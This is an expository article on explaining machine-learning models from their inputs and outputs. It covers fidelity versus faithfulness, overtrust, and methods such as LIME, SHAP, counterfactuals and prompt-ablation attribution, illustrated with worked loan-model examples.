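# Explaining AI models from inputs and outputs alone, and the risk of overtrust and oversimplification

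## What it means to explain a model without looking inside it

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters (a large neural network has billions) until the outputs fit the examples. The trained model is a mathematical function that takes an input *x*, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, and returns an output *f(x)*, such as a refusal or a diagnosis. Nobody chose the steps in between, and for a large network nobody can simply read them off the parameters.

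Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make such models understandable to the people who build them or are affected by their decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates its start as an organised field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme on the problem. Many XAI methods explain a model without examining its internals, either by looking at which outputs go with which inputs or by appealing to the model's purpose. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Páez objected that this amounts to trusting the model as one trusts an oracle. Judging his objection requires clear definitions, because writers on the subject use the same few terms in conflicting ways.

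A chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions, which seems to conflict with calling the model a "function". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model from the system around it. The model itself maps a text to a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the same text always yields the same probabilities. The answers vary because the surrounding software then picks a fragment, often at random.

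### Two ways of being a black box

A black box is a model whose inner computation is hidden from the person explaining it, or too complex for that person to follow. Rudin (2018) separates the two cases in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a score that American courts consult in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula private. Complexity may have little to do with why COMPAS is a black box, since Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well.

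Deep neural networks are the standard example of complexity. Anyone with a network's parameters can compute every intermediate value exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part, which is far more access than a biologist has to a cell. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers with this access still mostly do not know how the network works.

Commercial language models are usually black boxes in both senses. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note that outsiders typically reach these models through an interface that returns text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. They had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments because those interfaces returned no probabilities.

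Opacity caused by secrecy and opacity caused by complexity also have different remedies. A court could order the disclosure of COMPAS, and a statistician could probably make sense of it within days. Publishing the parameters of a large network would only put outsiders in the same position as its developers, who also struggle to understand it. How opaque a model is also depends on who is looking. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) defines opacity as a person's lack of knowledge of the elements of a system that matter for their purposes, so one model can be clear to an engineer and opaque to a parole officer. Decision trees, the textbook example of a readable model, become opaque to everyone once they have enough branches.

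### One decision or the whole model

A refused applicant wants to know why the bank's model turned her down, while a regulator wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. Páez calls the first goal understanding a decision and the second understanding the model; the XAI literature uses the labels "local" and "global". Both kinds of explanation cover the model's behavior, not the world. If a model gives low scores to people with past arrears, explaining the model can show that it does so, but doesn't establish whether arrears really lead to default.

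A global explanation does not necessarily go deeper than a local one. Kästner and Crook mention the partial dependence plot, a graph of how a model's average output changes as one input changes. It covers the whole model but shows nothing about the model's structure. An engineer who traces a single decision through the network's parts, by contrast, might learn a good deal about the mechanism behind that one output. Kästner and Crook use a third term, "holistic", for an account of how all the working parts of a trained system produce its behaviour, and they judge that no existing global method comes close to providing one.

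### The alarm clock

An alarm clock beeps at seven in the morning because the circuit connecting its buzzer to a power source has closed. It also beeps because its owner set it to wake her at seven. Páez takes this example from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, which uses it to distinguish mechanistic understanding, based on parts, processes and immediate causes, from functional understanding, based on functions, goals and purposes. Both explanations of the beep are true, and a person can know either one without the other.

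The functional one is often enough for prediction. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld draw here on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term "design stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain design and works properly. Someone who has never seen the inside of an alarm clock can set one and expect it to wake them. But this prediction depends on the clock working properly. If it stays silent, knowing that it was supposed to beep doesn't help anyone find the fault.

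A mechanistic explanation of a neural network identifies components, describes what each one does and shows how their organisation produces the output. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) takes this pattern from the philosophy of biology and notes that the useful components are often groups of neurons rather than single ones. Kästner and Crook describe an example in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied how an image classifier detects curves. They found that about 50,000 parameters implement a short procedure in which early units respond to simple edge-like patterns, later units combine these into lines, and the last units combine the lines into curves.

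Páez applies the concept of functional understanding to AI and widens it. He writes that functional understanding of a model's decision concerns both the model's purpose and the relation between its features and decisions. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's definition covers only purpose, so a bare regularity between inputs and outputs would not count as functional under it. Páez's definition therefore covers two things that depend on quite different evidence.

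A *statistical explanation* describes how outputs vary with inputs. A guest who notices over a month that the clock always beeps when the hour hand reaches a red marker can explain this morning's beep in a limited way, without knowing anything about the wiring or anyone's plans. For a loan model, a statistical explanation might be "applicants whose debts exceed half their income are almost always refused". Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the classical criterion from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, that *X* is statistically relevant to *Y* when P(*Y* | *X*) ≠ P(*Y*), meaning that learning *X* changes the probability of *Y*. This criterion is easy to meet. Hot weather meets it as an explanation of ice-cream sales, and so does the number of shark attacks, as they note in a footnote.

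A *purpose-based explanation*, which philosophers call teleological, appeals to a goal, a function or a reason. For example, "The model refused her because its job is to screen out people who are likely to default." The value of such an explanation depends on whether the model actually does that job, and stating the purpose doesn't show that it does.

A functional explanation leaves out a system's parts and their workings, but it can still be causal. An investigator who changes one input, holds the rest fixed and watches the output learns something causal about that input. Chlenski and colleagues measure effects this way, and caution that the effect they measure is not a complete internal mechanism. Purposes can also point to causes, since the owner set the clock because she wanted to wake at seven.

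### Other meanings of "functional"

Kästner and Crook call for "functional understanding" of AI, but they use the term in nearly the opposite sense. They mean knowledge of how the components of a trained network work together, which is mechanistic understanding in the terms of the alarm clock example. Páez recommends the same kind of understanding, but he uses "functional" for the kind he criticises.

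In the philosophy of psychology, a functional analysis explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler ones, as when a theorist divides face recognition into finding the eyes, finding the nose and comparing the distances. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, hold that such an analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once the missing structural details are filled in. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* presents the reply that functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation if what defines a task does not depend on the mechanism that performs it. This dispute matters less for AI than it may seem, because a table of inputs and outputs does not divide the model into sub-capacities whose mechanisms an engineer could then fill in.

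From here on, a functional explanation describes only a model's input–output relations or its purpose. A mechanistic explanation describes the model's parts, what they do and how they are organised to produce the output.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Many functional explanations use a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and then interpreted in its place. A surrogate can imitate the original well and still give a bad account of how it works, so these two qualities need separate names.

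*Fidelity* is how often the explanation or surrogate gives the same output as the model. For a surrogate *g* and a set of *n* test inputs, it is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(g, f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,]$$

Here the bold **1** equals one for agreement and zero for disagreement. When outputs are numbers rather than categories, researchers use a measure of closeness instead. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the model's output.

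Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone who earns under £20,000 and accepts everyone else. An auditor who cannot see this rule collects 1,000 past decisions. In this sample, every low earner lives north of the river and every higher earner lives south of it. The auditor's surrogate, "refuse if the address is north of the river", matches all 1,000 decisions, so it has 100% fidelity on the cases tested. But it is not faithful, because the model never uses the address. It would wrongly predict a refusal for a higher earner who lives north of the river.

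Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, included race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in all the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate a model that does not. She does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, but she argues that ProPublica could not tell from the surrogate whether it does.

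Researchers use the term "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing XAI tools, gives "faithfulness" and "truthfulness" as other names for fidelity, while *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classifies the comparison of a surrogate's outputs with the model's as "output faithfulness". Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the clearest distinction. *Behavioural* faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, which is fidelity. *Explanatory* faithfulness also requires the steps to match, so that over some range of data, the intermediate values the explanation implies at each layer are close to those the network computes. Checking this requires access to the network's internals. An outsider who can use a model only through a commercial interface can therefore measure fidelity but can only guess whether the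 steps match.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that explanations may never realistically meet a yes-or-no standard. One reason, from Rudin, is that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself.

Chlenski and colleagues compared how much language models agree on answers with how much they agree on what drives those answers. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". Then they deleted the prompt's sentences one at a time and recorded how much each deletion moved the answer. For the typical pair of models, one model's leanings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, compared with 45% for the effects of deleting sentences. Part of that gap is an artefact, since models that both get a question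 right will agree for that reason alone. Between one Llama model and GPT-4o, agreement on leanings fell from 66% to about 40% when the researchers looked at true and false answers separately. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the gap could reverse. The results still show that two models can match on answers while responding differently to the same evidence.

A surrogate with high fidelity to a model can still be inaccurate about the world. In experiments reported in *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely tracked a neural network's outputs but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

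### Trust, overtrust and overreliance

Páez argues that trusting a model involves deciding to accept its output and act on it. That decision depends on the person's goals, resources and appetite for risk, as well as on any explanation. Afroogh and colleagues use "trust" to mean a state of mind, confidence in the system, and "reliance" to mean depending on it in practice. The difference matters in experiments because a participant may report little confidence in a model and still follow it.

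*Overtrust is* trust beyond what the model's reliability warrants. *Overreliance* is acting on the model's output when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure overreliance because they can count it. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans with a model's verdict beside each. The model is wrong on 20, and she follows it on 15 of those, so her overreliance rate is 75%. That rate alone doesn't show that she trusts the model too much. If she would have misread 40 of the scans unaided, following the model every time would halve her errors, but all 20 remaining errors would count as overreliance.

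Páez claims that functional explanations encourage people to accept misleading simplifications of how a black box works, and to trust it without knowing whether its patterns will hold when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was built or tested on (a distribution shift). He could be right about what input–output relations and purposes can reveal about a model but wrong about how people behave when given an explanation, or the reverse.

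## Explanations from statistical relations between inputs and outputs

### Statistical relevance

The best-known account of scientific explanation in the mid-twentieth century came from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with the example of John Jones, who treated a cold with vitamin C. Nearly everyone who does that recovers within a week. These facts make Jones's recovery very likely, but they don't explain it, because colds clear up within a week anyway. Likewise, in another of Salmon's examples, Jones takes his wife's birth control pills, but this doesn't explain why he doesn't become pregnant.

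Salmon concluded that a factor helps explain an outcome by changing its probability, whether the resulting probability is high or low. In the full version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the investigator divides a population by relevant factors until no further division changes the outcome's probability within any group. The explanation consists of the outcome's overall probability, its probability in each group, and the group to which the case being explained belongs.

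In one example, only penicillin and the strain of the bacterium affect how fast patients recover from a streptococcus infection. Penicillin works only on non-resistant strains, so the patients fall into two groups, treated patients with a non-resistant strain and everyone else. Belonging to the first group explains a quick recovery even if only 20% of that group recover quickly. It equally explains a slow recovery, a consequence that Salmon accepted.

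Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have a high income and no past default, and refuses everyone else. Half of applicants have a high income, half have a past default, and the two are independent, so there are four types of applicant, each a quarter of the total. The form also asks for a postcode, which the model never uses, but everyone with a high income lives in postcode A and everyone else lives in postcode B.

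| Income | Past default | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | no | A | approve |
| high | yes | A | refuse |
| low | no | B | refuse |
| low | yes | B | refuse |

The model approves one applicant in four overall, but one in two of those with high incomes and one in two of those with no past default, so income and past default are both statistically relevant. Postcode is relevant too, because the model approves one in two applicants from postcode A. Salmon's procedure doesn't remove it. Once an analyst has divided the applicants by past default and either income or postcode, the other makes no further difference. Both divisions pick out the same quarter of the applicants.

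This is an example of a general weakness. According to the Encyclopedia, many different causal relations can fit the same relevance relations. For example, the pattern can be exactly the same whether *B* causes both *A* and *C*, or *A* causes *B* and *B* causes *C*.

Someone who can run the model, unlike an analyst who has only old records, can submit the same application with only the postcode changed and see whether the decision changes. Most of the methods below rely on some version of this test. They differ in which features they change, what values they substitute, and which questions they address. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists the usual questions: why the model made a particular decision, how the decision could have been different, and which inputs mattered most.

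### Average behaviour across many cases

Each point on a partial dependence plot is an average over many altered applications. For feature *j* and value *v*, the analyst takes a sample of *n* applicants, overwrites feature *j* with *v* for all of them, leaves their other features alone, and averages the outputs:

$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

Here $x_{i,-j}$ stands for applicant *i*'s features other than *j*. The model approves half of the applicants if the lender sets everyone's income to high, and none if the lender sets it to low. The approval rate is a quarter whichever postcode the lender gives everyone, so the plot for postcode is a flat line.

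Permutation importance measures how much worse the model's predictions become when a feature no longer carries any information. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant receives some other applicant's income, and compares the error before and after:

$$\text{PI}_j = \text{error}(f, X^{\text{shuffled } j}) - \text{error}(f, X)$$

Suppose the lender's model makes no mistakes on the original data. Shuffling incomes changes the model's decision for half of the applicants with clean records, so it gets about a quarter of all applications wrong. Income and past default each have an importance of 1/4, and postcode has an importance of 0. Unlike partial dependence, this calculation requires the correct answers as well as the model's outputs.

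Both methods separate income from postcode by creating applicants who could not have applied, such as people with high incomes in postcode B. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that such combinations were absent from the model's training data and will probably never occur in use, so the model's outputs for them can mislead. One fix is to shuffle a feature only among people who are alike in their other features, but Molnar and colleagues caution that this changes what the result means. In the lender's case, everyone in postcode A has the same income, so shuffling incomes within a postcode changes nothing, and income gets an importance of zero.

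A global surrogate is a readable model, often a decision tree or a list of rules, that imitates the original model across all cases. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, writes the aim as *M*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*), where *M* is the surrogate and *f* is the original model. To build a tree, the analyst collects inputs, records the model's output for each, and runs an algorithm that repeatedly chooses the yes-or-no question that best separates approvals from refusals. She fits the tree to the model's decisions, not to whether applicants repaid, because fitting it to repayment would produce a rival model. She then measures the tree's fidelity to the model and reads its branches.

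For the lender, the tree might begin with "Is income high?" and continue with "Is there a past default?". It could instead begin with "Is the postcode A?" and still have 100% fidelity, like the auditor's surrogate that relied on the address. Adding invented applicants to the data distinguishes between the two trees, but has the drawback already described.

In engineering, "surrogate" instead means a fast imitation of a slow simulation, such as a model of airflow. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way and notes that such a surrogate is often a black box itself.

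### LIME: a simple model around one decision

A model with thousands of features may have no simple surrogate model that imitates it well on all inputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed fitting a surrogate only near a single input. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), shows which parts of that input push the output up or down when the input changes slightly.

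LIME first describes the input in terms that a person can follow, usually as a list of parts that are present or absent. For a text the parts are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels. The algorithm makes many variants by removing random parts, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear model *g* to the results by minimising

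$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z')\big]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *z* is a variant, *z′* records which parts it contains, *D* measures its distance from the original *x*, and *σ* sets how quickly a variant's weight falls with distance. The term Ω keeps the explanation short by ruling out any *g* that uses more than *K* parts. In practice LIME picks the *K* parts with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. It then fits a weight for each of those parts by least squares, and these weights are the explanation.

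Suppose the lender applies LIME to an approved applicant with *K* = 2. Switching off a feature gives her a low income, a past default or the other postcode, which makes eight combinations. If each combination enters the fit once, and *D*² is the number of features switched off, then postcode drops out and the two features that the model uses each receive the weight

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

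With a very large *σ*, near and distant variants count equally and the weight is about 1/2. The weight is 0.73 at *σ* = 1 and approaches 1 when *σ* is very small. The importance of her income therefore depends on a setting the analyst chose. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in LIME's fitting that users should not overlook.

Even so, LIME can reveal faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts not used in training. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier that depends on this pattern would probably do badly on posts from elsewhere.

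Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches explains the label, because the tone is in all of them. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well, although a large error on the variants indicates the poor fit.

### Occlusion maps

An occlusion map shows where in an image the information lies that a classifier's output depends on. The analyst covers one patch with grey, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability of the original label falls:

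$$o_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } j \text{ covered})$$

She repeats this for every patch and colours the image by the results. If covering a dog's face lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.2, the face scores 0.7. Molnar and colleagues describe a related heatmap called a saliency map, which uses gradients. These are the rates at which the output changes with each pixel. Computing gradients usually requires access to the network, while covering patches only requires running it.

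Covering a patch with a grey square may not have the same effect as removing it, because the square itself may affect the classifier's output. Other methods replace the patch with the average of its neighbours or with a reference value that the analyst considers uninformative, and each choice can produce a different map.

Changing one feature at a time also gives scores that don't sum to the change in the decision. For the approved applicant, switching high income to low turns approval into refusal, so income scores 1. Having no past default scores 1 for the same reason. The scores sum to 2, although the decision can only move from 0 to 1. If the lender's rule had been "high income *or* no past default", both features would have scored 0, because either one would have been enough for approval.

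### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values address this by dividing the output among the features. They come from cooperative game theory, where the problem is how to share a payout among players who earned it together. Let the players join the team one at a time, credit each with the amount by which her arrival raises the payout, and average over every possible order of joining. For a model, the players are the features, and the payout *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. With *M* features in a set *F*, feature *i* receives

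$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The resulting scores show how much each feature contributed to the difference between this output and the average output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all explain an output as a base value plus one score per feature. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

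- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

LIME's fit to the lender's model violates local accuracy. With a very large *σ*, LIME's linear model gives the approved applicant 3/4, while the lender's model gives her 1.

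An exact calculation needs *v*(*S*) for every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the work by running a regression like LIME's, with the closeness weights replaced by

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

where *k* is the number of features present in the variant. With these weights the regression returns the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the explanation to match the model's actual output and its average output exactly.

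The theorem does not settle what *v*(*S*) should be. A model that expects three features cannot run on one, so the analyst has to fill in the rest. One option is to average over real applicants who share the known features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in this way. To make the calculation easier, they then allow an approximation that draws the missing features without regard to the known ones:

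$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\,]$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the set of missing features. The two agree when features are independent. In the lender's data, income and postcode are not. For the approved applicant, with features varied independently in the last column, the payouts are:

| Known about her | Conditional average | Features varied independently |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 |
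| high income | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no default | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| postcode A | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| high income, postcode A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| high income, no default | 1 | 1 |
| no default, postcode A | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

With three features, a feature joins first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and just after each of the other two in a sixth. Using conditional averages, income's score is

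$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The terms cover income joining first, after the clean record, after postcode, and last. Postcode has the same entries in the table as income, so it also gets 1/6. The clean record gets

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{5}{12}$$

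With features varied independently, adding postcode never changes the payout, so postcode gets 0. Income gets

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{3}{8}$$

and so does the clean record. Both sets of scores sum to 3/4, the distance from the average output of 1/4 to her output of 1.

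The conditional scores give credit to a feature that the model never uses. They also make a clean record look two and a half times as important as a high income, although the rule treats the two alike. The independent scores match the rule, but calculating them requires running the model on people with low incomes in postcode A, and there are none. This simple rule gives a clear answer for such people, but a trained network's output could be almost anything.

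Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things. The conditional scores measure how much an observer learns about the decision from each fact about the applicant, while the independent scores measure how much the output changes when someone sets each input. A regulator who wants to know whether the formula uses postcode needs the independent version. A chart labelled "SHAP values" doesn't show which version produced it.

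### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may not want a score for each feature. She may want to know what would have to be different for the model to approve her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering that directly, and discussed three uses for the answer: understanding a decision, contesting it and changing future decisions. In the simplest version, an algorithm searches for the closest input that receives a different output:

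$$\underset{z\,:\,f(z) \neq f(x)}{\arg\min}\ \lVert x - z \rVert_1$$

The distance is the sum of the changes across all features. For a refused applicant with a low income and a clean record, the answer is "If your income had been high, the model would have approved you." Postcode never appears in an answer, because changing it adds distance without affecting the model's decision.

Which input is closest depends on how the analyst measures distance, including how many pounds of income equal one past default. More than one input can be closest. For the approved applicant, a low income and a past default are equally close, and either would lose the loan. The closest input may also be one that no real applicant has, such as a high income with an address in postcode B.

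With images, the closest input that changes the label can look identical to the original. Wachter and colleagues therefore discuss counterfactuals alongside adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to make a model give a wrong output. Such a counterfactual describes the model correctly but gives a person nothing to act on.

### Removing parts of a prompt

The same methods apply to language models, where the features are passages, sentences or words of the prompt. Suppose a user pastes in twenty passages and asks where the director of a film was born. The model names a town, and the user wants to know which passages the answer depended on.

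The direct approach, occlusion applied to text, is to leave out one passage at a time and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. Chlenski and colleagues did the same with sentences. This takes one run per passage, which is slow for long documents and large models. *AttriBoT* (2024) collects shortcuts, one of which is to run the deletions on a smaller model. The smaller that model is, the less its scores match those of the model being explained.

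*ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, adapted the idea behind LIME. It works in four steps:

1. Split the prompt's context into passages or sentences.
2. Choose random subsets to keep. For each subset, run the model once and record the probability *p* that it gives to the original answer.
3. Convert each probability to its logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. Fit a linear model with the Lasso that predicts the logit from which parts were present. The weight of a part is its score.

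The procedure includes the third step because a linear model can predict any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the procedure to single tokens, calls logits the more natural target for this reason. On the logit scale, a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is about as large as a fall from 0.90 to 0.50.

The Lasso suits the task if most answers depend on only a few parts of the context, because it then needs fewer trial runs than there are parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrated this with Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. They counted a part as relevant if removing it changed a sentence's probability at least twofold.

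A linear model gives each part a separate score, but the question about the director needs two passages together, one that names the director and one that gives the birthplace. *SPEX* (2025), by Kang, Butler and colleagues, looks for such combinations. It treats the output as a function of which parts are present and rewrites that function as a sum with one term for every possible combination of parts, a form of Fourier transform. The lender's rule works the same way as the two passages, because it also needs both of its conditions. With *a* = 1 for a high income and *b* = 1 for a clean record, the rule becomes

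$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)^{a} - \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)^{b} + \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)^{a+b}$$

The last term is for the pair, and every term that involves postcode is zero. A prompt with 1,000 parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, far too many to calculate. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and uses a decoding algorithm from communications engineering to find the large ones. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 parts, while SPEX handles about 1,000. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part alone.

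*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of calls to the language model by first fitting a surrogate made of many small decision trees and then searching the surrogate for combinations. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, report that it achieves similar faithfulness with a tenth of the calls. They are more critical of SPEX overall, even though Yu co-authored both methods. They write that researchers have tried it on only a handful of datasets and find complex combinations of words hard to interpret. They also question a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The test compared SPEX's combinations with words that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer. Because the annotators marked only a flat list of words, their labels can't confirm that the model combined the words in a particular way.

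Deleting text can also create unrealistic inputs. Removing random words from a sentence usually leaves something nobody would write, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. Removing whole passages is less of a problem, because a prompt with half its passages missing still reads like one somebody might write.

### Explanations as statistics of a function

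These methods produce a plot, a tree, a handful of scores or a single altered application. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that such outputs belong to one family. A mean takes a large dataset and reduces it to a number. In the same way, an explanation takes a complicated function and reduces it to something small enough to read. Formally, it is a rule that takes a model *f*, a probability distribution over inputs 𝒟 and sometimes a particular input *x*, and returns a short list of numbers:

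$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

Bordt and colleagues accept that error rates and measures of fairness also fit this definition. In their view, calling something an explanation doesn't show that it is useful or faithful.

Shapley scores depend on 𝒟, so they can change even when the model does not. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a rich area, where 90% of applicants have high incomes, and keeps its model unchanged. With features varied independently, the approved applicant's Shapley score for income falls from 3/8 to 0.075, and her score for a clean record rises from 3/8 to 0.475. A high income is now so common that it hardly distinguishes her from the average applicant. An analyst who compares the two charts and concludes that the model has stopped using income would be wrong, because only the mix of applicants has changed.

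Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an *interpretation* if it captures an intuitive idea and the link between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard because anyone can understand what would have changed the decision, and the answer clearly concerns only one person. They argue that feature attribution scores do not meet it. The scores are supposed to show which features were important, but different methods give very different scores for the same output, so they cannot all be capturing the same idea.

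That argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. The mean and median of a set of incomes also differ, yet each has a clear meaning. In the lender's example, we could say which question each version of the Shapley calculation addresses. The objection is harder to answer when applied to the scores themselves. A score of 3/8 for income is the average amount by which revealing income raises the expected output, taken over six orders of revealing the applicant's features. That definition is precise, but a loan officer who reads that income was "important" is unlikely to have it in mind. Lundberg and Lee's theorem doesn't resolve this mismatch, because both sets of scores for the lender satisfy all three of its conditions.

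Bordt and colleagues compare these explanations to the p-value, which has a correct reading that scientists still often get wrong. They list misreadings that other researchers have documented, including the beliefs that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant, that a zero score for a protected characteristic makes a model fair, and that explanations reveal causes in the world. The lender's model illustrates the mistake about fairness, since postcode scores 0 when features vary independently, yet the model approves half of the applicants from postcode A and none from postcode B. Comparing the two approval rates reveals this disparity immediately. Where a statistic already measures the property of interest, Bordt and colleagues recommend using it instead of trying to infer that property from a general-purpose explanation.

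Treating an explanation as a statistic also means asking how uncertain it is. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually work from random samples, so a second run can give different scores. Molnar and colleagues observed that many methods report no margin of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the statistical view further and recommends running the same method on a copy of the network with random parameters. If the copy's scores look just as convincing, the original scores are not evidence of anything the model learned. Repeated runs can reveal noise and random copies can reveal false alarms, but an explanation that passes both checks still doesn't describe the steps between input and output. Later work has made this limit precise with theorems.

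Bordt and colleagues also doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust, the stated motivation for LIME. The model's error rate on new cases from the same population is already a suitable statistic for the narrower question of whether it will be right about the next thousand applicants.

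## Explanations from purposes, goals and stated reasons

A bank can explain why it refused a loan without any statistics by saying that its model's job is to screen out likely defaulters. Other purpose-based explanations cite the objective developers trained a model on, a goal its behaviour seems to serve, or a reason stated in its output. The value of all these explanations depends on what connects the cited purpose or reason to the model's behaviour.

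### When a purpose explains something

In 1976, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a way that purposes could explain features even though the effects come later, as when an alarm clock beeps before its owner wakes up. On his account, a function *F* explains a feature *X* if *X* results in *F*, and *X* is there because it results in *F*. Eyes meet this condition because animals that saw better left more descendants, although nobody intended it. An accidental scratch on a teapot doesn't meet it, even if the scratch helps the owner recognise her teapot. Lombrozo and Carey (2006) turned Wright's account into a psychological hypothesis in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*. As a rough test, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld ask whether the thing would probably lack the feature if the feature had not had that effect.

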